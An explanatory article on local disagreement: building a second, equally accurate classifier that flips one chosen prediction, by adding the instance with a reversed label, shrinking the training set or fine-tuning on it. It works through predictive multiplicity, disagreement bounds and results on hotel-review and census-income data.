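# Local disagreement: changing the training data to flip one chosen prediction while keeping test accuracy

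## What is local disagreement, and why would anyone want it?

In machine learning, local disagreement is the problem of finding a second model that predicts the opposite of a trained model on one given case but is about as accurate overall. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) named the problem in *Dissenting Explanations*. They worried about people who take a model's advice even when it is wrong, and proposed showing them a second model's reasons for the opposite answer.

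A classifier trained to spot fake reviews labels one review of the InterContinental hotel in Chicago deceptive. The reviewer calls the hotel "truly a hidden treasure", admires the arches over the indoor pool and advises booking well in advance. If a second, equally accurate classifier labeled the same review real, someone deciding whether to take it down could not settle the matter by deferring to the more accurate model. In the experiment the review comes from, a second classifier did label it real, but its accuracy was 79%, compared with 87% for the first. A solution to local disagreement has to flip the label while matching the first classifier's accuracy.

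The first classifier is the reference model, written f. The second is the dissenting model, g.

### Classifiers, errors and explanations

The reviews come from a dataset used in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), which studied how people work with a model's advice. The dataset contains 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews and 800 that paid crowd workers invented, all about 20 Chicago hotels. Lai and Tan put 80% of the reviews (1,280) into a training set, the examples a learning algorithm uses to set the model's parameters. The other 320 formed the test set. Because the algorithm never uses the test set, the share of test reviews the model gets wrong, its test error, is a fair estimate of how often it will be wrong on new reviews. Its test accuracy is the share it gets right. Their model, a linear support vector machine, in effect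 gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It got 87% of the test reviews right, while unaided people get between 50% and 62% right on this task.

A model of this kind is a binary classifier, which assigns each instance (here, a review) one of two labels. It usually computes a score, which a decision threshold converts into a label. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, set the threshold at 0.5 for most of their text classifiers but at 0.25 for hate speech, where the two classes were very unequal in size. A flip is a change in the predicted label of one instance, and it happens whenever the score crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip, and so is a drop from 0.95 to 0.05, though most people would consider the second more serious.

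Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still contradict each other if they make their mistakes on different points. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that for any model that makes mistakes, there could in principle be another that makes as many mistakes elsewhere. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a small example. A hundred data points sit on the corners of a square, 25 to a corner. The points on two diagonally opposite corners are positive and the rest are negative. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier can get at most three corners right. There are four ways to do this, each with a different corner wrong and an error of 25%. For every point, one of these four classifiers gives the opposite label from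 the other three.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) formalized the idea by defining the Rashomon set. Given a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, the set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. Loss is a numerical penalty for wrong predictions, and its simplest form is the error rate.

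Marx and colleagues define two measures of how much the models in such a set conflict. Ambiguity is the share of instances whose prediction at least one model in the set changes. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that any single model in the set changes. On the square, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%, because two classifiers that misclassify different corners disagree only on those two corners. An instance counts towards ambiguity exactly when someone could solve local disagreement for it with a model in the set.

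The last basic tool is feature attribution, which explains a prediction by listing the input features that most influenced it. Reingold and colleagues used LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, runs the classifier on the altered copies and fits a simple linear model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count more. The explanation is the words with the largest weights in that model. For the hotel reviews, Reingold and colleagues took the top 15 words and coloured those that pointed towards "real" orange and those that pointed towards "deceptive" blue.

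### The problem, stated exactly

In the formulation of Reingold and colleagues, the task is this. Given a reference model f, training data D and a test instance x, find a model g such that

- g(x) ≠ f(x), and
- Err(g) ≈ Err(f),

where Err is the test error, the number of test instances that a model labels wrongly divided by the number of test instances.

The true label of x is not given. The model g has to contradict f on x whether f is right or wrong there, so its disagreement is not evidence that f made a mistake. Since there are only two labels, exactly one of the two models is right about x. If f had 87% accuracy on the 320 test reviews, and someone found a dissenting model for each review, those models would be wrong about their chosen reviews 87% of the time.

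Almost everything about g may vary. It can be a different kind of model from f. In the hotel experiments, f was a linear model, and in several of them g was a neural network. Reingold and colleagues introduce f and g as two models trained on the same data, but their methods for local disagreement allow the training data to differ too.

The sign ≈ does not specify how large a difference in accuracy is allowed. Work on Rashomon sets offers some guidance, since ε sets the same kind of tolerance there. Marx and colleagues observe that a model slightly worse than the best one on the training data may perform better in deployment, so discarding it over a small difference would be hard to justify. They advise making ε wide enough that the set is very likely to include the model that will do best in deployment, and they suggest using confidence intervals for out-of-sample performance to choose that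 width. A more recent paper, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), measures error on test data, as local disagreement does, and treats the right tolerance as dependent on the application.

If a model's true accuracy is 87%, its measured accuracy on 320 hotel reviews will vary by about two percentage points either way (one standard error), depending on which reviews landed in the test set. A g at 86% or 88% is therefore as good as f for any practical purpose. A g at 79% gets about 26 more reviews wrong than f, which is hard to call "about equal". A Rashomon set limits only how much worse than the reference a model can be, so a better model always belongs. It seems sensible to read ≈ the same way, because a dissenting model that beats f is stronger evidence against it.

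The definition doesn't specify how to obtain g, so copying f and adding a rule that reverses the label on x would meet both conditions. The test error would change by one review in 320, about 0.3 of a percentage point. But this g would be useless as a source of argument. When LIME deletes words from x and runs g on the altered copies, nearly all of them still get f's label, so the resulting explanation would be more or less f's own. The problem is interesting because of an unstated expectation that g is learned from data by some recognisable process, and that its label on x is consistent with its labels on similar cases.

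Reingold and colleagues meet that expectation in two ways. Someone with the training set can find g by adding x to the set with the opposite label, reducing the number of other examples so that x has more influence, and training a new model. Someone with only the trained model f can continue training it on x alone until its label for x changes. Yang and colleagues instead look for training examples whose removal would flip the prediction, and Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, change the labels of a few training examples.

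### Explanations as arguments

Reingold and colleagues argue for local disagreement on the grounds that an explanation is better treated as an argument for the model's recommendation. Explanations are usually thought to help a person understand a model, but a list of highlighted words does not prove that a review is fake. It selects the points in favour of "fake", and a wrong prediction gets such a list just as a right one does. The person who decides is in the position of a judge, and a judge who hears only one side is likely to be swayed by it. They note that in a legal decision with serious consequences, hearing both sides is a matter of due process.

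Their evidence comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which reports user studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Lai and Tan found something similar on the hotel reviews. Once participants could see the predicted label, adding an explanation raised their accuracy about as much as telling them that the model performed well, as we would expect if explanations work partly as an endorsement. However, Lai and Tan's participants trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. Reingold and colleagues also cite experiments with mazes in which explanations reduced overreliance, which is how often people follow a model's prediction when it is wrong. The explanation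 of a maze solution is a path, and anyone can check whether a path leads out. Reingold and colleagues intend their argument for tasks where no such check exists.

The proposed remedy is a dissenting explanation. If f(x) ≠ g(x), then an explanation of g's prediction on x is a dissenting explanation to the explanation of f's. Any explanation method can be used. Only the predictions have to differ, so in principle the two explanations could highlight many of the same words while supporting opposite conclusions. The definition also doesn't require g to be accurate. The problem of local disagreement adds that condition, because people can discount explanations from a model that is usually wrong. LIME can also show the words that count against f's prediction within f itself, but f makes its prediction despite those words, whereas g makes the prediction they support.

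*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) made the closest earlier argument and went further. Miller compares two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always announces an answer and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against. Miller argues that decision support should be like Prudence and need not recommend anything, because a recommendation fixes people's attention on one option. Reingold and colleagues keep the recommendation and add a second adviser like Bluster who disagrees with the first. This requires a smaller change to existing systems, but people may still side with whichever adviser is more emphatic.

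When the model is right far more often than not, though, an argument against it usually supports the wrong answer, and anyone it persuades ends up worse off. Experiments are needed to tell whether the benefit when the model is wrong outweighs this harm. In the paper's own experiments, which used reviews chosen so that f was right only about 60% of the time, dissenting explanations lowered overreliance without significantly reducing accuracy.

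If a judge should hear the other side, they should hear it in every case. Global disagreement trains a single model g to differ from f on as many instances as possible, but the models that Reingold and colleagues trained this way differed from f on fewer than 30% of test instances. On the rest, the judge would still hear only one side. Local disagreement therefore seeks a model that differs from f on the particular instance being judged.

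People affected by a model's decision may want a dissenting model to help them challenge it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) observes that if one model denies a loan that an equally accurate model would approve, the applicant may have grounds to question how fair and objective the decision was. Frohnapfel and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets, and they argue that when equally good models conflict on a case, none of them can decide it reliably. Yang and colleagues give the example of a student who gets a poor mark from an automated essay grader. If the mark depends on a handful of training essays, and the student can show that those essays were mislabelled or irrelevant, that may be a reason to overturn the mark.

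### Changing the model, not the input

Local disagreement changes the training data to get a different prediction, whereas two better-known methods change the input x and leave the model f as it is. The first, a counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender turns down a person with an income of £30,000, who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The second, an adversarial example, is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong, such as a loan application that is approved because the applicant falsely reported two extra pets. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) shows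 that the same optimisation can produce both, by searching for an input x′ that is close to x and that f assigns to the desired class. On Freiesleben's account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual explanation must be as close to x as possible.

In local disagreement, the applicant's income stays at £30,000 and the number of pets stays the same, but the model changes. A counterfactual explanation is therefore useful to someone who accepts the lender's model and wants to know what to do next time, while a dissenting model is useful to someone who thinks their circumstances were already good enough and that a different, equally good model would have approved the loan.

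The counterfactual datasets of Kim and colleagues are closer to local disagreement, since they also hold x fixed. Their method searches for a version of the training data, with at most m labels changed, on which the same learning algorithm produces a model with a different prediction on x. It limits how much of the data may change and sets no condition on the new model's accuracy, whereas local disagreement allows any amount of change to the data but limits the loss of accuracy.

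| | What changes | What stays fixed | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | the input x | the model f | the new input is as close to x as possible |
| Adversarial example | the input x | the model f | the new input resembles real data, and f gets it wrong |
| Counterfactual dataset | some training labels, and through them the model | x and the learning algorithm | at most m labels change |
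| Local disagreement | the model, by any route | x | test error stays about the same |

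## Why does a model trained to disagree leave most instances untouched?

The cheapest way to supply the other side of every case would be to train one dissenting model and use it throughout. Reingold and colleagues tried this before they turned to single instances. They define the global disagreement between f and g on a dataset D as the share of its instances on which the two models predict different labels:

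δ(f, g) = (number of x in D with f(x) ≠ g(x)) / |D|

Global disagreement is the problem of using f and the training data to find a model g that maximizes δ, the fraction of test instances on which f and g give different labels, while keeping Err(g) ≈ Err(f). On both datasets tested, every g with accuracy close to f's kept f's label on more than four fifths of the test instances. This is largely because at least one model must be wrong wherever the two disagree, so δ can't exceed Err(f) + Err(g).

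### The ceiling

With two labels, each test instance falls into one of four groups: both models are right, both are wrong, only f is wrong, or only g is wrong. Two models that are both right give the same label. Two models that are both wrong also give the same label, because there is only one wrong label to give. So f and g differ exactly where one of them is wrong and the other is right. Adding Err(f) and Err(g) counts the shared mistakes twice, and taking them out leaves

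δ(f, g) = Err(f) + Err(g) − 2 × (share of instances where both err).

It follows that δ cannot exceed Err(f) + Err(g), and it equals that sum only if the two models have no mistakes in common. Reingold and colleagues state the bound in this form. Marx and colleagues had already proved a version for Rashomon sets, in which discrepancy is at most twice the reference model's error, plus the tolerance ε. They treat the true labels, f's predictions and g's predictions as three points, so the distance between the two sets of predictions is at most the sum of their distances from the true labels.

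In the hotel experiments, f mislabelled 38 of the 320 test reviews, an accuracy of 88%. If g also makes 38 errors, it can differ from f on at most 76 reviews, or 24%, and only by correcting all 38 of f's mistakes and making 38 new ones. Both models would then be right on the other 244 reviews. No training method can exceed this limit without making g less accurate than f. The limit falls as f becomes more accurate, and at 99% accuracy it is 2%.

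In practice the limit is tighter, because g learns from the same data as f and is unlikely to correct all of f's mistakes. Disagreement consists of corrections (f wrong, g right) and new errors (f right, g wrong). For g to be at least as accurate as f, its new errors cannot outnumber its corrections, so it can disagree with f on at most twice as many instances as it corrects. For example, if g corrects 15 of f's 38 mistakes, it can disagree with f on at most 30 reviews, about 9% of the test set, without being less accurate.

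Two models usually share many of their mistakes. In the experiments of *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), pairs of image classifiers trained on the same data with different random seeds disagreed at a rate roughly equal to their test error. That is half the maximum possible rate, so at least half of each network's mistakes fell on images that the other network also got wrong. Current language models also share many mistakes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models, where 0 means that two models err independently and 1 means that they err on the same questions. The average was 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. Two review classifiers as accurate as f would differ on 21% of reviews if their errors were independent, but on only 11% to 13% with correlations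 like Chen's.

With more than two labels, models can disagree a little more often, because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. The proofs in *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) separate these disagreements from those where one model is right. The disagreement rate still can't exceed Err(f) + Err(g), since every disagreement needs at least one mistake. When two language models are both wrong, they disagree much less often than they could. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even across different companies and architectures.

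### Two ways to train for disagreement

Reingold and colleagues tried two changes to the training loss. One is a penalty for agreeing with f. In its simplest form, the loss to minimise is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)],

where n is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the true label of example xᵢ, ℓ is the ordinary loss, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula in the paper has ≠ where = belongs, and minimising it as printed would make g more like f. This is evidently a slip, because the version they trained with points the right way:

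(1/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), f̄(xᵢ)).

Here f̄(xᵢ) is the opposite of f's label for xᵢ. This second version is needed because a count of agreements changes in jumps, and gradient descent requires a loss that changes smoothly. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that g assigns to the given label.

The other change gives every training example that f gets wrong a weight of 1 + λ, while the others keep a weight of 1. The idea comes from boosting, which builds a series of models, each trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones, and then combines them. Reingold and colleagues skip the combining step and use g alone.

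They remark that the two objectives are equivalent if ℓ is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This is correct, but the two λs are not the same number. Under the penalty, a single training example adds the following to the loss:

| | g is right | g is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| f is right | λ | 1 |
| f is wrong | 0 | 1 + λ |

A mistake by g therefore costs an extra 1 − λ where f is right and an extra 1 + λ where f is wrong. Only the ratio of the two affects which g is best. Reweighting with parameter λ′ gives a ratio of 1 + λ′, so the methods match when

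λ′ = 2λ / (1 − λ).

A penalty of 0.5 corresponds to a reweighting parameter of 2, which makes f's mistakes count three times as much as other examples. A reweighting parameter of 50 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.96.

The table shows why the conversion fails at λ = 1. At that value, the loss is the same whether g is right or wrong on the examples that f gets right. Above it, being wrong on those examples gives a lower loss, so the g with the lowest loss is f with every label reversed. On the hotel reviews, that model would disagree with f on every review and have an accuracy of 12%. Reingold and colleagues report in a footnote that training with larger penalties, such as λ ≥ 1, was unstable under a variety of settings.

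At λ ≥ 1, the fault lies in the objective, which no longer favours accuracy where f is right. The switch from counting agreements to cross-entropy is probably not to blame. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with three or more classes, two common smooth substitutes for a count of disagreements can miss the model that disagrees most, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the model. With two classes, both losses reduce to cross-entropy on the opposite label and cannot fail in this way.

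With cross-entropy, however, the two methods are no longer equivalent. On an example that f gets right, the penalised loss is lowest when g gives the correct label a probability of 1 / (1 + λ). That is 0.91 at λ = 0.1, 0.67 at λ = 0.5 and exactly 0.5, the usual decision threshold, at λ = 1. So the penalty pushes g's scores towards the threshold on every example that f gets right. Reweighting doesn't do this, because it never rewards a wrong label.

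### Corrections and new errors

For the hotel reviews, g was a neural network with one hidden layer that used the same word features as f. The results below are averages over five random seeds. Reingold and colleagues report accuracy, disagreement and the share of f's mistakes that g corrected. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and f's 38 mistakes, rounded to whole reviews.

| Method | λ | Accuracy of g | Disagreement with f | f's mistakes corrected | Corrections (reviews) | New errors (reviews) |
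|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 88.9% | 8.7% | 40.1% | 15 | 12 |
| Penalty | 0.1 | 88.3% | 8.8% | 38.9% | 15 | 13 |
| Penalty | 0.25 | 85.9% | 10.9% | 34.2% | 13 | 22 |
| Penalty | 0.5 | 80.7% | 16.6% | 35.7% | 14 | 40 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 85.9% | 8.7% | 28.4% | 11 | 17 |
| Reweighting | 1 | 86.5% | 8.6% | 30.5% | 12 | 16 |
| Reweighting | 10 | 85.4% | 10.8% | 35.3% | 13 | 21 |
| Reweighting | 50 | 82.6% | 14.9% | 40.1% | 15 | 32 |

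With the penalty at 0.5, disagreement nearly doubled, from about 28 reviews to 53. All of the increase came from new errors. Corrections fell slightly, and g lost eight percentage points of accuracy. A judge who consulted this g would therefore see more disagreements than with an unpenalised network, but slightly fewer in which g was right.

Reweighting did somewhat better. Raising λ from 0 to 50 added about 20 disagreements, of which four or five were corrections, and lowered accuracy by about three points. But the reweighted network started with lower accuracy. At λ = 0 neither method changes the loss, and the rows differ because the penalised network updated its parameters after every 10 examples and the reweighted one after every 100. The less frequent updates alone lowered accuracy by three points, as much as the strongest reweighting did.

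The penalty probably produced so few corrections because f made few mistakes on the training set, and both methods learn where f goes wrong from those mistakes. A linear model with a weight for every word can fit 1,280 reviews very closely. Reingold and colleagues mention that reweighting needed the larger batches so that each would include at least one of f's mistakes. If f is right on almost the whole training set, the opposite of f's label is almost always the wrong label, and the penalty does little more than lower the new model's confidence on every review. Scores near the threshold then cross it easily, and there is no reason for those crossings to coincide with f's mistakes on the test set.

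The second dataset was a version of the Adult income data, a standard benchmark for predicting people's income bracket from census records. This version used 2018 records from Hawaii. Again, f was a linear model and g was a neural network. The last two columns show shares of the test set, assuming that f's error was 25%.

| Method | λ | Accuracy of g | Disagreement with f | f's mistakes corrected | Corrections | New errors |
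|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 75.4% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Penalty | 0.1 | 75.6% | 7.4% | 16.5% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Penalty | 0.25 | 75.3% | 10.8% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Penalty | 0.5 | 70.6% | 27.3% | 43.6% | 10.9% | 16.4% |
| Reweighting | 0 | 76.6% | 9.1% | 22.1% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Reweighting | 0.5 | 76.0% | 13.1% | 30.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Reweighting | 1 | 74.8% | 18.0% | 37.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
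| Reweighting | 5 | 56.0% | 56.3% | 70.0% | 17.5% | 38.8% |

In the caption to these results, Reingold and colleagues give f's accuracy as 88%, which is the figure for the hotel reviews and cannot be right here. If f had been wrong on only 12% of the test set, a g that differed from it on 6.1% and corrected 13.5% of f's mistakes would have had an accuracy of about 85%, but they report 75.4%. The rows with little disagreement all imply that f's accuracy was about 75%.

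On the income data, f is inaccurate enough to put the ceiling at 50%, and the methods produced more disagreement than on the reviews. Reweighting with λ = 1 doubled the disagreement to 18% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. About half of the added disagreements were corrections. Beyond that, accuracy dropped quickly. The penalty with λ = 0.5 reached 27% disagreement but lowered accuracy by nearly five points, and the only g that contradicted f on most of the test set was right just 56% of the time. At roughly equal accuracy, the highest disagreement was 18% on the income data and 9% to 11% on the reviews.

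The same arithmetic reveals an inconsistency in the user study with the hotel reviews. The dissenting model, g, had a reported accuracy of 79% and disagreed with f on 32 of the 320 reviews. If both figures are right, g corrected at most about three of f's mistakes. But participants saw 20 of those 32 reviews, and f got eight of them wrong, which means g got those eight right. At least one of the reported numbers must be wrong, and g's true accuracy was probably higher than 79%.

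### One model for everyone, or a new one for each instance

The model g makes a mistake whenever it disagrees with f on an instance that f gets right. If a single g is used for all instances, these mistakes all count toward its error rate, and it reaches the allowed limit long before it has disagreed with f everywhere. Local disagreement allows a different g for every instance. The g for one review can make a single error there and agree with f on the other 319, and that error doesn't count against the g for the next review.

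Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that any single model in a Rashomon set changes, and ambiguity is the share changed by at least one model in the set. In the square example of Marx and colleagues, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. The labels that the four classifiers give to each corner show why the two differ.

| Corner | True label | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
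|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + (wrong) |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − (wrong) | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − (wrong) | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + (wrong) | − | − | − |

Suppose A is the reference model. B, C and D each get (1, 1) right, where A is wrong, and each gets a different one of the other three corners wrong. Each therefore disagrees with A on 50% of the points, the maximum for two models that each have 25% error. Together, the three disagree with A on every point.

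The error rate limits discrepancy but not ambiguity, for which it only affects how many models are needed. Contradicting f on the 282 hotel reviews it gets right requires models that are wrong on those reviews, and a model as accurate as f makes only 38 mistakes. Seven such models could cover at most 266 reviews, so at least eight are needed. If f were 99% accurate, at least 99 would be needed.

Real data can leave less room for disagreement than the square does. Marx and colleagues studied records of defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. On the task of predicting rearrest for any crime, the most accurate linear classifier they could find had an error of 32.7% on the training data. They then used integer programming to search all linear classifiers with an error within one percentage point of that. The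 classifier that disagreed most with the original changed the predictions of 17% of people, and 44% of people had a prediction that at least one classifier changed. With an error this high, the maximum possible discrepancy is 66%, so the 17% found is about a quarter of that maximum. It is lower because linear classifiers with 18 input features can't produce every possible pattern of mistakes.

One defendant's prediction in that dataset could be flipped with few other changes. The baseline predicted rearrest. Marx and colleagues found a classifier that predicted the opposite and had the same error as the baseline to one decimal place, 32.7% in training and 33.4% on test data. It changed under 1% of the training predictions and none of the test predictions. The classifier that maximised disagreement also flipped this prediction, but it changed 16.8% of the training predictions and had an error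 about one percentage point higher. The additional changes don't help someone who wants to contest only this prediction.

Across the eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. So even with a new model for each person, linear classifiers within one point of the best accuracy may be unable to flip the predictions for most people in most of these datasets. Other kinds of model may be able to flip more.

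The amount of disagreement found also depends on how thorough the search is. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions on the rearrest data with different amounts of regularisation, a standard way to reduce overfitting, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of only 10%. Most of the conflicts that the full search found did not appear among these models. Measuring ambiguity from a pool of ordinarily trained models therefore gives a lower bound.

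Even so, such pools can contain a lot of conflict. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained sets of 50 neural networks on medical images, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer within each set. For one architecture, the networks labelling breast ultrasound scans averaged 88.5% accuracy, nearly the same as f on the hotel reviews. Two networks of that accuracy can differ on at most 23% of the scans, but for half of the 156 test scans, at least two of the 50 networks gave conflicting diagnoses. On images of blood cells, where the networks were about 99% accurate, the most accurate architecture produced conflicts on just 1.2% of test images. Fifty networks with an error of 0.8% could in principle have produced conflicts on 40% of the images, but these networks mostly made the same mistakes.

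Lockfisch and colleagues describe error as the "space" for disagreement, and their comparison of a smaller and a larger version of one architecture supports this. On the ultrasound scans, the larger version was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of scans on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 points. On three other datasets, accuracy and agreement both hardly changed. The number of good models predicts disagreement less well than error does. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy than varying the order of the training data did, but those networks contradicted each other more.

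*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less conflict between models than the COMPAS figures might suggest. The study used records of more than 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build simple scoring models with similar accuracy. On average, the models agreed substantially more than the minimum possible for such a set. That is reassuring for anyone worried about swapping one model for another, but less so for a particular prisoner, because high average agreement doesn't rule out high ambiguity. If each of 100 models departed from the reference on a different 1% of prisoners, any two of them would agree on 98% of cases, yet every prisoner would have a model that disagreed with the reference.

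## How is one chosen prediction flipped, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Reingold and colleagues tested both of their procedures for local disagreement on the hotel reviews. The first retrains the model with the chosen review x added under the opposite label. It flipped 72% of predictions with no loss of accuracy, or 91% with a loss of nearly four percentage points. The second trains the finished model further on x alone. It flipped about 78% within 20 steps and kept accuracy at 88% or higher.

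### Adding x to the training data

The first procedure has four steps.

1. Take f's label for x and reverse it.
2. Keep some or all of the 1,280 training reviews.
3. Add x, with the reversed label, to the reviews kept.
4. Train a new linear SVM on this set. If it gives x the reversed label, it is the dissenting model g.

Reingold and colleagues ran this at five training set sizes. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy figures and the 320 test reviews.

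| Training reviews kept | Predictions flipped | Accuracy of g | Test errors of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 38 |
| 640 | 72.3% | 88.9% | 36 |
| 320 | 91.0% | 84.4% | 50 |
| 160 | 98.7% | 78.0% | 70 |
| 80 | 100% | 67.5% | 104 |

The paper concludes that the procedure succeeds more than 90% of the time without a significant loss of accuracy. In the first row of the table with a success rate above 90%, g has an accuracy of 84.4%, which means it makes about 12 more errors than f. This drop is probably real, because it is two standard errors for a test set of this size and accuracy keeps falling in the next two rows. Whether it is "significant" depends on how much loss is acceptable. If the limit is one or two points, the success rate is 72%. Reaching 91% requires a g that is wrong on nearly a third more reviews than f.

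The table uses one training-set size for all reviews, but someone who wants to contest a single prediction can start with the full training set and halve it until the prediction flips. If every review that flips at one size also flips at the smaller sizes, 54% of reviews need no reduction, another 18% need one halving and 19% need two. The dissenting models found this way would average 86.5% accuracy. Only about 9% of reviews would need a model with an accuracy of 78% or less.

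The last two rows are weak evidence of the added example's effect. A model with an accuracy of 67.5% contradicts f on at least a fifth of the test reviews because it makes many more mistakes than f. Some of the flips in the bottom row would therefore have happened without adding x.

### Why a smaller training set helps

An SVM has no simple formula for the effect of one added example, but least squares does, and it shows why shrinking the data works. Suppose a linear model gives x the score w·x and predicts the positive label when the score is above zero. The training labels are +1 and −1, and training picks the weights w that minimise the sum of squared differences between scores and labels. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training examples, and let s be the score of x before anyone adds it. The leverage of x is

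h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

It is large when x has features, or combinations of features, that are rare in the training data. If s is positive and we add x with the label −1, its new score is

s′ = (s − h) / (1 + h).

To see this, write A for XᵀX and b for Xᵀy, where y is the list of training labels. The original weights are then A⁻¹b. Adding x with the label −1 turns A into A + xxᵀ and b into b − x. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind, gives

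xᵀ(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = xᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + h).

Multiplying both sides by b − x gives the new score, because xᵀA⁻¹b is s and xᵀA⁻¹x is h.

The new score is a weighted average of the old score s and −1, with −1 getting the weight h / (1 + h), where h is the leverage of x. The new score is negative, and the prediction flips, exactly when h is greater than s.

The average leverage of the training examples is the number of features divided by the number of examples, so halving the training set roughly doubles the leverage of a typical x. Suppose a model has 50 features and an instance has average leverage and a score of 0.3. For simplicity, assume the score before adding x is the same at every training set size.

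| Training examples | Leverage h | Score after adding x |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 250 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 125 | 0.40 | −0.07 |

The flip comes once the training set has fewer than 50 / 0.3, or about 167, examples.

Adding several copies of x has a similar effect without discarding anything. With k copies, the new score is (s − kh) / (1 + kh), so the prediction flips when k is greater than s / h. In the example with 1,000 training examples, six copies bring the score to exactly zero and a seventh makes it −0.04. Reingold and colleagues report no experiment with copies, but judging by the formula, copies would probably reduce accuracy less than shrinking does.

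The cost of copying depends on how much the scores of other inputs move. When k is just large enough to bring the score of x to zero, the score of another input z changes by

−s × (zᵀA⁻¹x) / h.

If x has average leverage, the root-mean-square change in score across the training examples is s divided by the square root of the number of features. With 50 features and s = 0.3, that is about 0.04. The score of x falls by 0.3, while the score of a typical training example changes by only about 0.04, so only examples already close to the threshold change predicted label. Discarding seven eighths of the data, by contrast, makes the model's scores less reliable for every input.

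For the hotel reviews, a model with a weight for every word often has more weights than training reviews, and then XᵀX has no inverse. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to A. The formula for s′ still holds with the new A, but the average leverage is lower and less than doubles when the amount of data is halved.

The second difference is that the model is an SVM. In a standard SVM, the weights are a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a number between 0 and a fixed limit. Once x reaches the limit, its contribution can't grow, however wrong the model is about it. Under least squares, an example counts for more the worse the model fits it. The SVM's limit may be why many reviews did not flip with the full training set. Removing other reviews reduces the evidence against the new label, and copying x raises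 the limit on its total contribution.

Even so, one review among 1,281 flipped its own label more than half the time, probably because most reviews contain a few words that hardly any other review uses. Training can lower the score of x by changing the weights of those words, which would also explain why accuracy did not drop in the first two rows.

### Training the finished network on x alone

The second procedure needs no training data. It starts with the weights of f, here a neural network, and changes them in small steps that lower the loss on x with the reversed label. After each step it checks the network's prediction for x, and it stops when the prediction changes. The resulting network is g.

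| Steps until the label changed | Share of test reviews | Accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 19.7% | 90.2% |
| 5–10 | 20.9% | 89.2% |
| 10–15 | 18.1% | 88.6% |
| 15–20 | 19.1% | 88.3% |
| More than 20 | 22.2% | 86.9% |
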